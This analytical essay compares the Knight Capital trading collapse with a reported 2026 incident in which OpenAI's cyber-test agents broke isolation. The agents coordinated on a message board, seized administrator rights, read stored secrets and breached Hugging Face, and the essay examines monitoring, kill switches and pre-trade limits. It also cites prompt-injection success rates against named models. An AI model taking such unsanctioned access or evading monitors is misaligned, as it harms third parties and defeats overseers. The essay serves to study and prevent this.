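| 19 July, 12:03 | Were active in OpenAI's own cloud systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert |

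The date of the first unauthorised action depends on what counts as one. The file on 20 April is the earliest that OpenAI found, and its timeline first shows the agents using the store to reach outside addresses on 26 May. For the attack on Hugging Face, 8 July is the best starting point. OpenAI had brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July that removed some of the earlier weaknesses, so the agents had to find a new way out.

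The alert came 11 and a half days later, on 19 July. OpenAI's responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 that day, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, when staff had blocked new runs of the test. Further shutdowns followed until 29 July.

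In the OpenAI incident, about 98 percent of the response time, counted from 8 July, passed before the alert. At Knight, most of the time passed after people had noticed the error. Counted from 26 May, the OpenAI incident looks more like Knight's, because a team at OpenAI saw the behaviour at about the time it began, but the company didn't start stopping the runs until almost eight weeks later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals. On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The test itself probably made this harder to judge, because a model that is supposed to attack software shows signs of an attack even when it behaves as intended. On 5 July, responders found a serious intrusion, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not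 know about the messages between agents or understand their importance. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. It has since acknowledged that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The agents' messages would have been a useful signal. Wijk and colleagues date the first unsanctioned messages to 17:00 on 8 July at the latest, and the start of the main message board to about 23:00. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI had intended these agents to work in isolation, so there should have been no messages, and a comparison like the one missing at Knight would have raised an alert at the first one.

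Internet access was harder to check in this way. OpenAI's rules varied by workload, and some agents had permission to browse, so a monitor could treat a web request as a warning sign only if it could check what that agent was allowed to do.

Hugging Face found the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that used language models to sort security signals and linked several of them. The intruders had moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a severe signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts had not reliably done so before.

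The agents were also much slower than Knight's router. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed 7,677 actions from 11 July, the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds on average. Knight made some 1,500 trades a second. Dubach's summary of the same timeline puts the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. At that pace, people would have had time to intervene if they had known what was happening, as would the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

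Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, but it could not tell whom to call. In the Knight collapse, by contrast, the NYSE could see which broker had sent each order. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

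OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag worrying activity. It claims that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made the claim about its own system after learning what to look for.

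It also gave no figure for false alarms, which affect whether people keep paying attention. Suppose a monitor reviews 20,000 runs a day and agents break the rules in two of them. If it wrongly flags one percent of the rest, staff receive about 200 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and the real ones may go unheeded, as Knight's e-mails did.

Some of the agents' steps also took less time than the 30-minute target allows. On 11 July they uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 and obtained the first secrets three minutes later. By 05:04 they had posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board for other agents to use. If the monitor had first flagged the upload and the notification had taken the full 30 minutes, it would have arrived at 05:05.

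## From noticing to stopping

Knight's router stayed connected to the exchanges while staff looked for the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the problem in live trading. The team had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Diagnosis and the decision to stop, two of the five parts of the response time, probably account for most of the minutes after the exchange's call.

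### The search for the cause

The SEC recorded only one thing staff tried, a repair that failed. The only detailed sequence of their actions is in a second-hand account, *The Knight Capital Disaster*.

In that version, trading in about 150 stocks looked wrong from the open, and Knight called in engineers and quantitative researchers, who design trading strategies. Staff suspected a bug in the researchers' work, so they shut off the new and experimental strategies but left the retail programme running because its code had been on the servers for several days without errors. Engineers later worked out from the logs that the strategies' orders were correct and that SMARS was filling them many times over.

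This fits the SEC's finding that staff could not quickly tell where the positions in the 33 Account came from. Other details are doubtful. The writer claims the fault eventually spread to almost every stock on the market, but the SEC counted 154.

If the sequence is right, Knight's staff switched off suspect systems during the accident, but only one at a time. Suppose ten systems could be at fault and checking each one takes three minutes. On average, staff would find the faulty system after 16.5 minutes, which would cost $168 million at Knight's average rate of loss. They could instead switch off all ten and restart them one by one, watching each for three minutes. The search would take as long, but the faulty system would do harm for only three minutes, at a cost of about $31 million.

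### The failed rollback

Rolling back the new code on the seven healthy servers was a reasonable thing to try, because a new fault often comes from the latest change. This one did, but the old code was safe only while no order carried the reused flag. On 1 August, orders with the flag were arriving at SMARS and kept arriving after the rollback.

Knight cannot have tested the old code with orders that carried the reused flag, because a test would have started Power Peg. If SMARS divided these orders evenly among its eight servers, restoring the old code raised the share that reached Power Peg from one-eighth to all of them.

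The rollback also destroyed the best clue. Until then, seven servers had handled the flagged orders correctly and one had not, so comparing the servers would have pointed to the eighth. Afterwards, all eight failed in the same way.

Either of two precautions would have limited the damage. If staff had disconnected SMARS before changing it, a wrong repair would only have delayed their return to trading. If they had removed the new code from a single server and watched its orders, they would soon have seen Power Peg start there, while two servers were faulty instead of eight.

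### Whether to stop or diagnose first

A firm that suspects a fault can leave the system running while it diagnoses the problem, or stop the system and diagnose it afterwards. Let p be the probability that the system is faulty, d the time diagnosis would take, C the cost of a needless stop, and r the harm rate, as before. Stopping first pays when:

p × r × d > C

At Knight's average loss rate, five minutes of diagnosis cost about $51 million. If a needless stop costs $5 million, stopping first pays as soon as the probability of a fault exceeds about 10 percent. The $5 million is purely illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on it. It also depends on how long diagnosis takes:

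| Time to diagnose | Needless stop costs $1 million | Needless stop costs $5 million | Needless stop costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10% | 49% | Never pays |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 10% | 39% |
| 15 minutes | 0.7% | 3% | 13% |

The rule sets the threshold for stopping slightly too high. A stop is needless only if the system turns out to be sound, so C should strictly be multiplied by 1 − p. In the $5 million example, this lowers the threshold from 10 to 9 percent.

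The table also partly supports diagnosing first. If staff can find the fault in a minute, a quick look is reasonable unless they already have strong suspicions. But people looking for a fault rarely know how long they will need. During Knight's 45 minutes, staff may have thought every five minutes that they were close to an answer. A deadline fixed in advance removes the temptation to keep looking. For example, Knight could have had a rule to disconnect SMARS if the 33 Account exceeded its limit and nobody could explain why within one minute.

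Knight's losses may have grown slowly at first. Under the two alternative assumptions used earlier, the first five minutes would have cost $9 million or $6 million, so the threshold for a $5 million stop would be 56 or 83 percent. The next five minutes would have cost $27 million or $17 million, which lowers the threshold to just under 20 or 30 percent. By then, the 33 Account was dozens of times over its limit and the exchange had probably called, so staff could be almost certain that something was wrong.

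Knight's staff did not know which system was at fault. SMARS handled roughly a tenth of the firm's trading, so a firm-wide stop might have cost ten times as much as stopping SMARS, or $50 million. At that cost, even if a fault was certain, a firm-wide stop would roughly break even compared with five minutes of diagnosis. Compared with 15 minutes of diagnosis, it would save about $100 million.

The share of alarms that are real also matters. Suppose a firm receives 50 alarms a year, and five of them are real. Stopping every time would waste $225 million on 45 needless stops and prevent about $254 million in losses. If only one alarm were real, the firm would waste $245 million to prevent a $51 million loss, and would do better to investigate before stopping.

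Stopping is often less disruptive for AI agents. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June 2026 that the cyber test did not need to stop, a pause would probably have wasted some computing time and caused a delay. The signs of an intrusion were ambiguous, but with so little to lose, even a modest probability of one would have justified a pause.

### What a stop costs a market maker

A market maker earns no money while it has stopped trading. Retail brokers send their orders to its competitors in the meantime, and some of those brokers may not come back. The firm also keeps the shares it held when it stopped, and it cannot offset a fall in their price without trading.

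A short stop does not necessarily break a market maker's obligations to an exchange. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) gives two European examples from 2021. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same requirement and waived it in exceptional circumstances such as extreme volatility.

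These rules make it easier for a firm to stop trading, but stopping may harm other traders. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. The NYSE was sending price data to the public feed late, by more than 20 seconds on average for several stocks, while its direct feed was almost on time. Many trading firms compare the two feeds as a safety check, and their systems stopped trading when the feeds differed. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but together the stops left fewer buyers in a falling market.

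US regulators concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant part in the crash, while later researchers cited by Min and Borch consider the data problem critical. Either way, the calculation above omits the effect on other traders. Stopping a faulty system usually helps them, as it would have in the 75 stocks whose prices Knight distorted, but stopping a system that is working properly can make matters worse if the market is already short of buyers.

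### A firm that stopped as a precaution

Min and Borch drew on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades futures with machine-learning models. The firm let them read its incident reports.

In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that connected Tyler Capital to its trading system near Chicago. The system was in the exchange's data centre and went on trading normally, but staff in London could no longer monitor it closely. An automatic alert notified them, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had already written. He switched to a slower monitoring tool provided by the exchange, decided it was not good enough, and stopped all trading in the affected market with the firm's kill switch.

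Trading firms routinely use kill switches when losses become excessive. Tyler Capital had lost no money and had no evidence of a fault, but it could no longer see as clearly what its system was doing. That meant a fault would have taken longer to notice and diagnose, so by the calculation even a small probability of one justified stopping.

Even so, Tyler Capital took almost 30 minutes from learning of the problem to carrying out the stop. At Knight's average rate of loss, that delay would have cost about $305 million. Min and Borch note that the problem did not affect Tyler Capital's trading, and they expect most firms to react much faster to a critical failure. But Tyler Capital had advantages that Knight lacked, including an alert that worked and a person clearly in charge. Min and Borch conclude that firms may need automatic responses as well as good procedures.

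In 2018 Tyler Capital also rehearsed a disaster, hiring a US law firm to simulate its trading strategies building up large, aggressive positions while its monitoring was defective. Staff had to relax some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers judged Tyler's protections extremely strong, but it still tightened some monitoring procedures afterwards. Tyler is a favourable example, since it had agreed to be named and considered itself a leader in risk management. Min and Borch cross-checked its claims against documents and with staff at different levels, but thought it had probably gone further than most of its competitors.

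Their article also revisits a long argument about accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that accidents are bound to happen, and that safety measures can cause new ones by adding unexpected interactions. Other researchers studied organisations such as aircraft carriers, which operate dangerous technology with few accidents, and credited their habits of reporting and rehearsing. Knight's rollback supports Perrow's point about safety measures, because the repair spread the fault. But Knight had neither rehearsed nor written down a response, so the accident does not show that good organisation would have failed.

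### How quickly people retake control

The best measurements of how fast people take over from automation come from research on cars that partly drive themselves. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most of the studies used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until an alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

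The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In one experiment with an average below one second, drivers only had to brake at a bright red stop sign. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were about a second faster the next time, while those holding a device such as a phone were 1.33 seconds slower. In a few studies that compared types of alarm, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal. Rehearsal and a clear alarm therefore help, but Knight's staff had neither.

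*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and warns against designing for the average. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, and times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The review also finds that drivers given very little time tend to respond quickly but badly.

At Knight's average rate of loss, 2.72 seconds would have cost about $460,000 and 19.79 seconds about $3.4 million, and Knight could easily have absorbed either. But Knight's staff needed much more time than the drivers in the experiments, who know that they may have to take over and receive a signal when they must. Each driver has one vehicle with familiar controls and needs nobody else's permission to act. Liang and colleagues count the time only until the driver's first deliberate input, which may be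 a touch on the brake. The studies therefore measure how long drivers take to notice the signal, make a simple decision and act, and largely leave out the time needed to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Knight's staff had to find the faulty system among many before they could repair it.

A trading firm's task is more like the driver's if it stops the system before trying to repair it. Someone who only has to disconnect a specified system when a specified alarm sounds can practise doing so, and may need seconds or a few minutes. The driving figures give a rough lower limit on the time needed to stop the system, but they can't be used to estimate how long a repair will take.

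### Price spikes shorter than a second

Some market events end before even a prepared person could act. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, analysed share prices at millisecond intervals and found many extreme moves that lasted less than a second. They argued that markets had abruptly entered a phase in which only machines interact, because people can no longer intervene in real time.

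An earlier version of the research, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), covers prices on several exchanges from 2006 to 2011. The crashes it reports lasted under 650 milliseconds and the upward spikes under 950. The fastest average response time in the driving studies was 690 milliseconds, for people who were waiting to respond, so even they would have reacted after the crashes had ended. Drawing on this and related research, Min and Borch estimate that there are about 14 small flash crashes per trading day.

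The role of machines in these events is less certain than the events' speed. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events in the US stock market over different years and found that liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price, played the dominant part in how they arise. A single order could therefore cause a spike if few shares were on offer, even with no algorithms competing. Henrichs and colleagues agree that fast trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene.

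Knight's accident lasted about 2,800 times as long as the longest of these spikes. People could have stopped it, although each trade happened too fast for them to react. A sub-second event is over before anyone can stop it, even without trying to understand it first, so the only useful decisions are those made beforehand.

### Human approval in a trading agent

AI agents often take minutes or hours to complete a task, which gives a person time to check their decisions before they take effect. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) compares human approval with automatic approval in a trading agent that has been running since August 2026. The agent is built on large language models and trades on a paper account, which uses real market prices but no real money. Each night it reviews the day and proposes changes to its trading strategies. Code checks that each proposal starts from the current version of the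 strategy and does not give the agent more authority.

Zhang, who operates the system, first approved or rejected each of these changes himself. He later let them take effect automatically if they passed the code checks.

| | Human approval | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Proposals from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Proposals that failed the code checks | 0 | 0 |
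| Proposals the operator rejected | 2 | Not reviewed beforehand |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours | About 2 minutes |

The human decisions took between 11 minutes and 80.7 hours, and the longest ran over a weekend. Such a delay matters little for a change to a long-term strategy, but it would matter much more for a change meant to limit a growing loss.

Both rejected proposals followed a rise in share prices. The strategies were set to buy after a fall, and the agent proposed buying some shares closer to the current price. The operator thought that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. The proposals contained no mechanical error for the code checks to block. Zhang did not report the account's returns, so it is unclear whether the operator or the agent judged better.

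Under automatic approval, the operator still reviewed the agent's work, but later. The agent added 19 trading rules in this period, and he removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. In the largest case, the agent added the same exit rule to four strategies on 31 August, and he removed it from all four on 8 September. He may have removed rules for reasons other than thinking them wrong. But a harmful rule could do damage for about a week, whereas under human approval it would have waited 8.8 hours without doing any.

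Zhang's fallback was a limit on losses. If the account fell by more than a set fraction from its peak, changes would again need the operator's approval until he reset the system, but trading would continue. The losses never reached the limit, so the fallback remains untested, just as Knight's old code was untested with the new orders. The operator could test it on a paper account, without risking real money, by setting the limit low enough to trigger it.

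The human check also depended on what the operator could see. Four strategies were once inactive for days, with all their stop-losses (orders to sell if the price falls too far) off, while every screen showed the strategies as normal. The operator found this through a manual check, then added a permanent warning label for strategies the system was not monitoring.

This is weak evidence for choosing between the policies. The same person designed the system, made the decisions and interpreted the results. Under human approval, he made only six decisions on the agent's nightly proposals, and he wrote down his reason for the two rejections afterwards. The two policies also ran one after the other in a changing market, with no money at stake. Zhang therefore does not claim that either policy is safer.

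In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) told central bankers that as agents spread, firms probably cannot count on a person to approve everything an agent does. She thought that more sophisticated rules for governance and accountability may be needed, and raised the possibility of market-wide stops. She added that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly.

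Whether a person can approve every action depends on how many there are. AllPath processed 119 proposed changes in seven and a half weeks, few enough for one person to read them all. Knight's router made about 1,500 executions in an average second. At ten seconds per approval, one person would have needed about four hours to approve them.

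## Limits checked before each action

The SEC adopted automatic limits on orders in November 2010, before the Knight accident, although they are often described as a response to it. The limits are part of Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, apart from some provisions that the SEC postponed to 30 November. The whole rule had been in force for eight months when Power Peg started, and the SEC found that Knight had been breaking it since at least July 2011.

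Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, but exchanges had already enforced it against their own members. WilmerHale's client note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists two such cases, including a December 2011 settlement between Nasdaq and Jefferies, which joined the rescue of Knight less than eight months later.

The rule depends on pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. They work at the speed of the router, so they can stop trades that a person watching a screen could only react to afterward.

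### What the rule requires

The SEC's main worry in 2010 was "naked" access, in which some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, without the broker checking the orders first. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38 percent of daily US share trading.

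It also gives an example similar to the Knight accident, in which a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight built up unwanted positions more slowly, at about $295 million every two minutes, but continued for 45 minutes.

The rule covers a broker's trading for itself as well as for its customers. Its main requirements are:

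| Requirement | What the broker has to do |
|---|---|
| Credit and capital thresholds | Reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past an amount set in advance |
| Price and size checks | Reject orders at implausible prices or in implausible sizes, singly or over a short period |
| Duplicate detection | Reject orders that appear to repeat earlier ones |
| Legal checks | Reject orders that would break trading rules, such as orders in a stock whose trading has stopped |
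| Control | Keep the checks in its own hands and not leave them to the customer |
| Review and certification | Review the controls at least once a year and have the chief executive certify that they comply |

The SEC set no figures for these limits. Controls must be "reasonably designed", and each broker chooses thresholds that suit its business and customers. This lets one rule cover very different firms, but makes it harder to tell whether a particular limit is good enough. WilmerHale noted in October 2013 that the SEC had not yet issued formal guidance. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* followed in April 2014, but it gives staff views and is not a rule.

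The SEC estimated that a broker would spend $51,000 on average to build or substantially upgrade its controls, and $47,300 a year to maintain them. A firm as large as Knight would probably have paid more. But on 1 August, Knight lost an average of $51,000 every 0.3 seconds.

### Where Knight put its checks

Knight checked for erroneous orders in three systems that handled orders before they reached its router, SMARS. These checks could catch a customer's mistake, such as an order for a million shares instead of a thousand. But the 212 customer orders on 1 August were small and valid, so they passed. The error arose later, inside SMARS, and the SEC found that Knight had no adequate check between SMARS and the exchanges.

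One control did apply to orders as they passed through SMARS. Knight limited the price of each parent order, and so of its child orders, to 9.5 percent above the best offer for a purchase or 9.5 percent below the best bid for a sale. The limit did not apply to orders received before the open for the opening auction, including the 212.

If the cap had applied, it would have helped in the worst cases. Wizzard Software had closed at $3.50, so Knight would have stopped buying at roughly $3.83, while the price went above $14. But the cap limited only the price of each order, not the number of orders. In a heavily traded stock, Power Peg could have bought millions of shares without moving the price by 9.5 percent.

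Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that had been sent and not yet filled. Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically, and it had not connected the $2 million limit on the 33 Account to any control that could.

Knight's systems automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a set amount. The firm had not extended this protection to the router, which was supposed only to carry out other people's decisions.

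### How Knight passed its own reviews

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and concluded that they complied. According to the SEC, the review largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so it could miss a necessary control even if every listed one worked.

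The first full description of Knight's controls, written in September 2011, left out the firm's Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. Staff also disagreed on whether some review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed.

In the annual certification for March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that neither he nor the eight senior employees who signed supporting statements had intended it. The correct wording would not have stopped Power Peg, but it would have made his certification false.

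Knight had a chance to find the gap in October 2011, when it lost $7.5 million. On Monday morning, its Lead Market Making desk was still using test data left over from a weekend disaster recovery rehearsal.

Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added the test data to a checklist for disaster rehearsals. These changes made the same accident less likely, but would not have limited a different system with a different fault. A firm-wide cap on exposure would have covered both the quoting desk and SMARS. Knight also left the quoting desk out of the written description of its controls until July 2012, nine months after the loss.

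When the SEC announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke of its enforcement division proposed a better test for such reviews. He said brokers must ask, for each component of each system, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would then limit the harm.

### How the limits work

The Chicago Fed listed several controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including limits on the number of orders in a given period, the position a firm can take in a day, and the money it can lose. The software does a short calculation for each limit on every order, but whether a limit works depends on its details.

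A common way to cap orders per second is to give the router a store of permits. Each order uses one permit, and new permits arrive at a fixed rate until the store is full. When the store is empty, the software rejects the order. Suppose the store holds 500 permits and refills at 100 a second. A normal burst of 300 orders passes without delay. A faulty router that tries to send 1,500 orders a second empties the store in about 0.4 seconds, and after that only 100 orders a second get through.

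The cap slows the error but does not stop it, so the firm also needs a limit on the total. Over 45 minutes, about 270,000 orders would still pass. If each produced one trade at Knight's average loss per trade, the firm would lose about $31 million.

**A position limit that counts open orders.** For purchases of a stock, the software applies this test to each new order:

shares held + shares in open buy orders + shares in the new order ≤ limit

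Suppose the limit is 10,000 shares, and a firm holds 6,000 and has open orders to buy another 3,000. The software accepts a new order to buy 1,000 shares but rejects one for 2,000. When an open order turns into a trade, its shares count as held instead of open, so the total stays the same. When the firm cancels an open order, those shares no longer count toward the limit.

When the SEC consulted on the rule, one firm asked it to count only completed trades. The SEC refused because a firm can take on exposure very quickly by sending orders. At Knight's average pace, a one-second delay in reporting trades would have let through another $2.5 million of unwanted positions, more than the entire limit on the 33 Account.

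The SEC allowed firms whose orders rarely lead to trades to discount their open orders. If only five percent of a firm's orders normally trade, it may count $40 million of open orders as $2 million. The discount is based on normal trading, so if a fault makes the router send orders at prices that other traders accept immediately, the whole $40 million can turn into trades. The SEC requires firms to keep checking the accuracy of the models they use for the discount, but a firm can hardly observe how its orders will behave during a fault that has not happened yet.

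The limit also has to add purchases and sales together. Knight's long and short positions nearly cancelled out, so a limit on the $350 million difference between them would have counted only about five percent of what Knight had accumulated.

A single limit is harder to enforce when orders go to several exchanges through separate checks. The SEC's solution is to divide the limit among the exchanges. A customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges can have $200,000 at each. Even if the customer has used little of the limit elsewhere, the broker may not raise it at one exchange, because the check there has to work as if the customer had reached the limit at all the others. Dividing the limit leaves some of it unused but requires no central count.

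A duplicate test checks each new order against a record of recent orders. It rejects the new order if the same account has already sent too many with the same stock, direction, size and price within, say, the last second.

This is difficult in a router, which is designed to send repeated orders. If it splits a purchase of 1,000 shares into ten orders for 100, a simple duplicate test would block most of them. To tell Power Peg's surplus orders from correct ones, the router would also have had to compare the orders it sent with the orders it received.

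A **limit on losses** seems the most direct protection, but it can trigger late when an error moves prices. While Knight was buying a stock, it pushed the price up, so the shares it had already bought appeared to gain value. In the simple price model used earlier, a firm that has bought Q shares has paid an average premium of kQ/2 on each, while the current price is kQ above where it began. The firm therefore has a paper profit of kQ²/2, equal to its loss once the price returns to its starting level. Small trading costs on each purchase would reduce the paper profit, but a loss limit could still fail to trigger during the buying, so it works best as a backup to a limit on position size.

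### Delay and blocked trades

Trading firms resist such checks mainly because checking takes time. Among the firms the Chicago Fed interviewed, most of those that build their own trading systems applied fewer checks to some strategies so they could trade faster. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order, which gave them a reason to check less.

In its response to the consultation, the SEC accepted that the rule would probably slow orders down, reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, and that it could restrict some smaller trading firms. One firm warned that separate risk systems "could destroy the business model" of certain brokers and options traders. The SEC judged that the benefits justified these drawbacks.

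A rule that binds every broker also weakens the objection. A broker that adds a check alone may lose customers to a faster one, but if all brokers must add it, each loses some speed and much less of its competitive position. The SEC noted that some brokers had declined to offer naked access because of the risk, and feared that competition would eventually force them to offer it. Checks on an exchange's own servers have a similar advantage because they delay every member equally.

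A more serious objection is that a limit tight enough to stop a runaway router quickly may also stop one that is working properly on the busiest day of the year, when customers most need to trade. One firm told the SEC that it would be hard to set the test for duplicate orders without rejecting genuine ones. The SEC answered that brokers could adapt the test to each customer's habits and past orders. It also suggested warning staff as exposure approaches a limit, so they can act before the limit blocks anything.

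An early warning helps only when exposure grows slowly enough for staff to respond. If a firm receives a warning at 80 percent of a $100 million limit, and its exposure normally grows by $1 million a minute, staff have 20 minutes to decide whether to raise the limit. At Knight's average pace, they would have had eight seconds. The warning gives a firm that is simply busy time to adjust, and the limit stops a runaway system.

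The SEC and the Chicago Fed disagreed somewhat about how many firms should check the same order. Brokers feared that every firm in a chain would have to repeat the checks, and the SEC assured them that the rule did not require several layers. The Chicago Fed found that some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's checks, which did not always stop erroneous orders, and recommended that every firm in the chain have its own. Knight's case supports the Chicago Fed's position, at least within a single firm. Knight's checks came before the router, so a second layer after it would have examined different orders instead of repeating the first.

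### Later rules and errors

WilmerHale observed that several of the SEC's findings against Knight, such as the lack of a second check on new code, resembled Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), a rule the SEC proposed in March 2013 and adopted in November 2014. The rule requires covered organisations to keep their systems reliable and secure, test them, and report serious failures to the SEC.

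Regulation SCI covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, the industry's self-regulatory bodies, the larger alternative trading systems and the firms that combine market data into public feeds. It doesn't cover most brokers, so the market access rule would still be the main rule for a broker with Knight's faults. The SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers in March 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

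Attention under the market access rule has moved from whether limits exist to whether they work. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that periodically test their controls and base the chief executive's annual certification on the results. Knight's chief executive had to rely on reviews that mostly listed the firm's controls.

Merrill Lynch had limits but set them too high. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle SEC charges that its controls had failed to prevent at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or more than 60 days of normal trading.

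Citigroup's limits stopped only part of a mistaken order on 2 May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell a group of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly entered an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. In May 2024 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

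The Financial Conduct Authority criticised Citigroup for having no hard block (a limit that nobody can override) to reject the whole order. The trader received a pop-up with warnings, but he could override it without scrolling down to read them all. Such a warning is weaker than a hard block because it relies on the person who has just made the mistake.

The algorithm was designed to sell the shares gradually over the day. This pace acted as an accidental rate limit, which gave the trader time to cancel more than 99 percent of the order that had passed the controls. SMARS had no similar limit.

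### Spending, rate and permission limits for AI agents

When an AI agent uses a tool, the model writes a request, such as a payment or an order for shares, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can check every request against a limit before acting, in the same way that a check placed after Knight's router could have examined every child order.

An operator can instead write the limit into the agent's instructions, such as "do not spend more than $500 a day". The model may follow this most of the time, but it can miscount, and an attacker can try to override the instruction through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, e-mail or other text the agent reads. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites tests in which such attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2 percent against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 percent against Gemini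 3.1 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 68 percent. A check outside the model does not process the planted text, so the text cannot make it allow a payment over the limit.

A spending limit for an agent needs the same care as a position limit. The payment software should count each payment against the limit when the agent requests it, not when it completes, or the agent can send many requests before the first one counts. Running several copies of an agent raises the same problem as trading on several exchanges. If ten copies each compare only their own spending with the $500 limit, together they can spend $5,000. The operator can keep one shared count or give each copy a $50 limit.

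A rate limit restricts how many actions the agent can take in a period. If the software allows 20 e-mails an hour and a person checks the sent messages every hour, a faulty agent can send about 20 wrong e-mails before someone sees them.

Permission limits define which actions the agent can take. They are the most useful protection against harm that a single action can complete. An agent that only needs to read a database can use an account without permission to delete, and the database will then reject any delete command, no matter why the agent sent it.

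The agent must also be unable to change the limit, because a check that runs on a machine the agent can control is little better than an instruction. OpenAI's test agents, for example, gained administrator rights over a shared software store.

### Missing limits in academic trading agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined 15 designs for trading agents published between 2023 and 2026. Seven had officially released code, and none of those enforced a stop-loss, a position cap or a loss limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, a widely used design, the stop-loss was a field that the model filled in when it wrote its report. FinAgent contained a strategy with a stop-loss, but the program never used it. The QuantAgent paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent for managing risk, but the released code contains neither.

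These gaps resemble Knight's, because in both cases a limit on paper was not connected to anything that could block an order. They are less serious in one respect, because none of the seven releases could send an order to a market. The releases are research prototypes that produce trading decisions or run tests on past prices. One would become dangerous if someone connected it to a brokerage account without adding the missing limits.

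A US broker handling these orders would still have to apply the market access rule, but its credit limit is meant mainly to protect the broker and the market. A customer with $50,000 in an account could lose most of it without reaching the broker's limit.

The audit relied partly on a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which inspected each release in three separate runs. The runs agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings. The researchers also searched the code automatically for order submissions and risk limits, and settled disagreements by reading the relevant lines. It is easier to find that a program has no position limit than to judge how good a limit is, so that finding is more reliable than the finer ratings.

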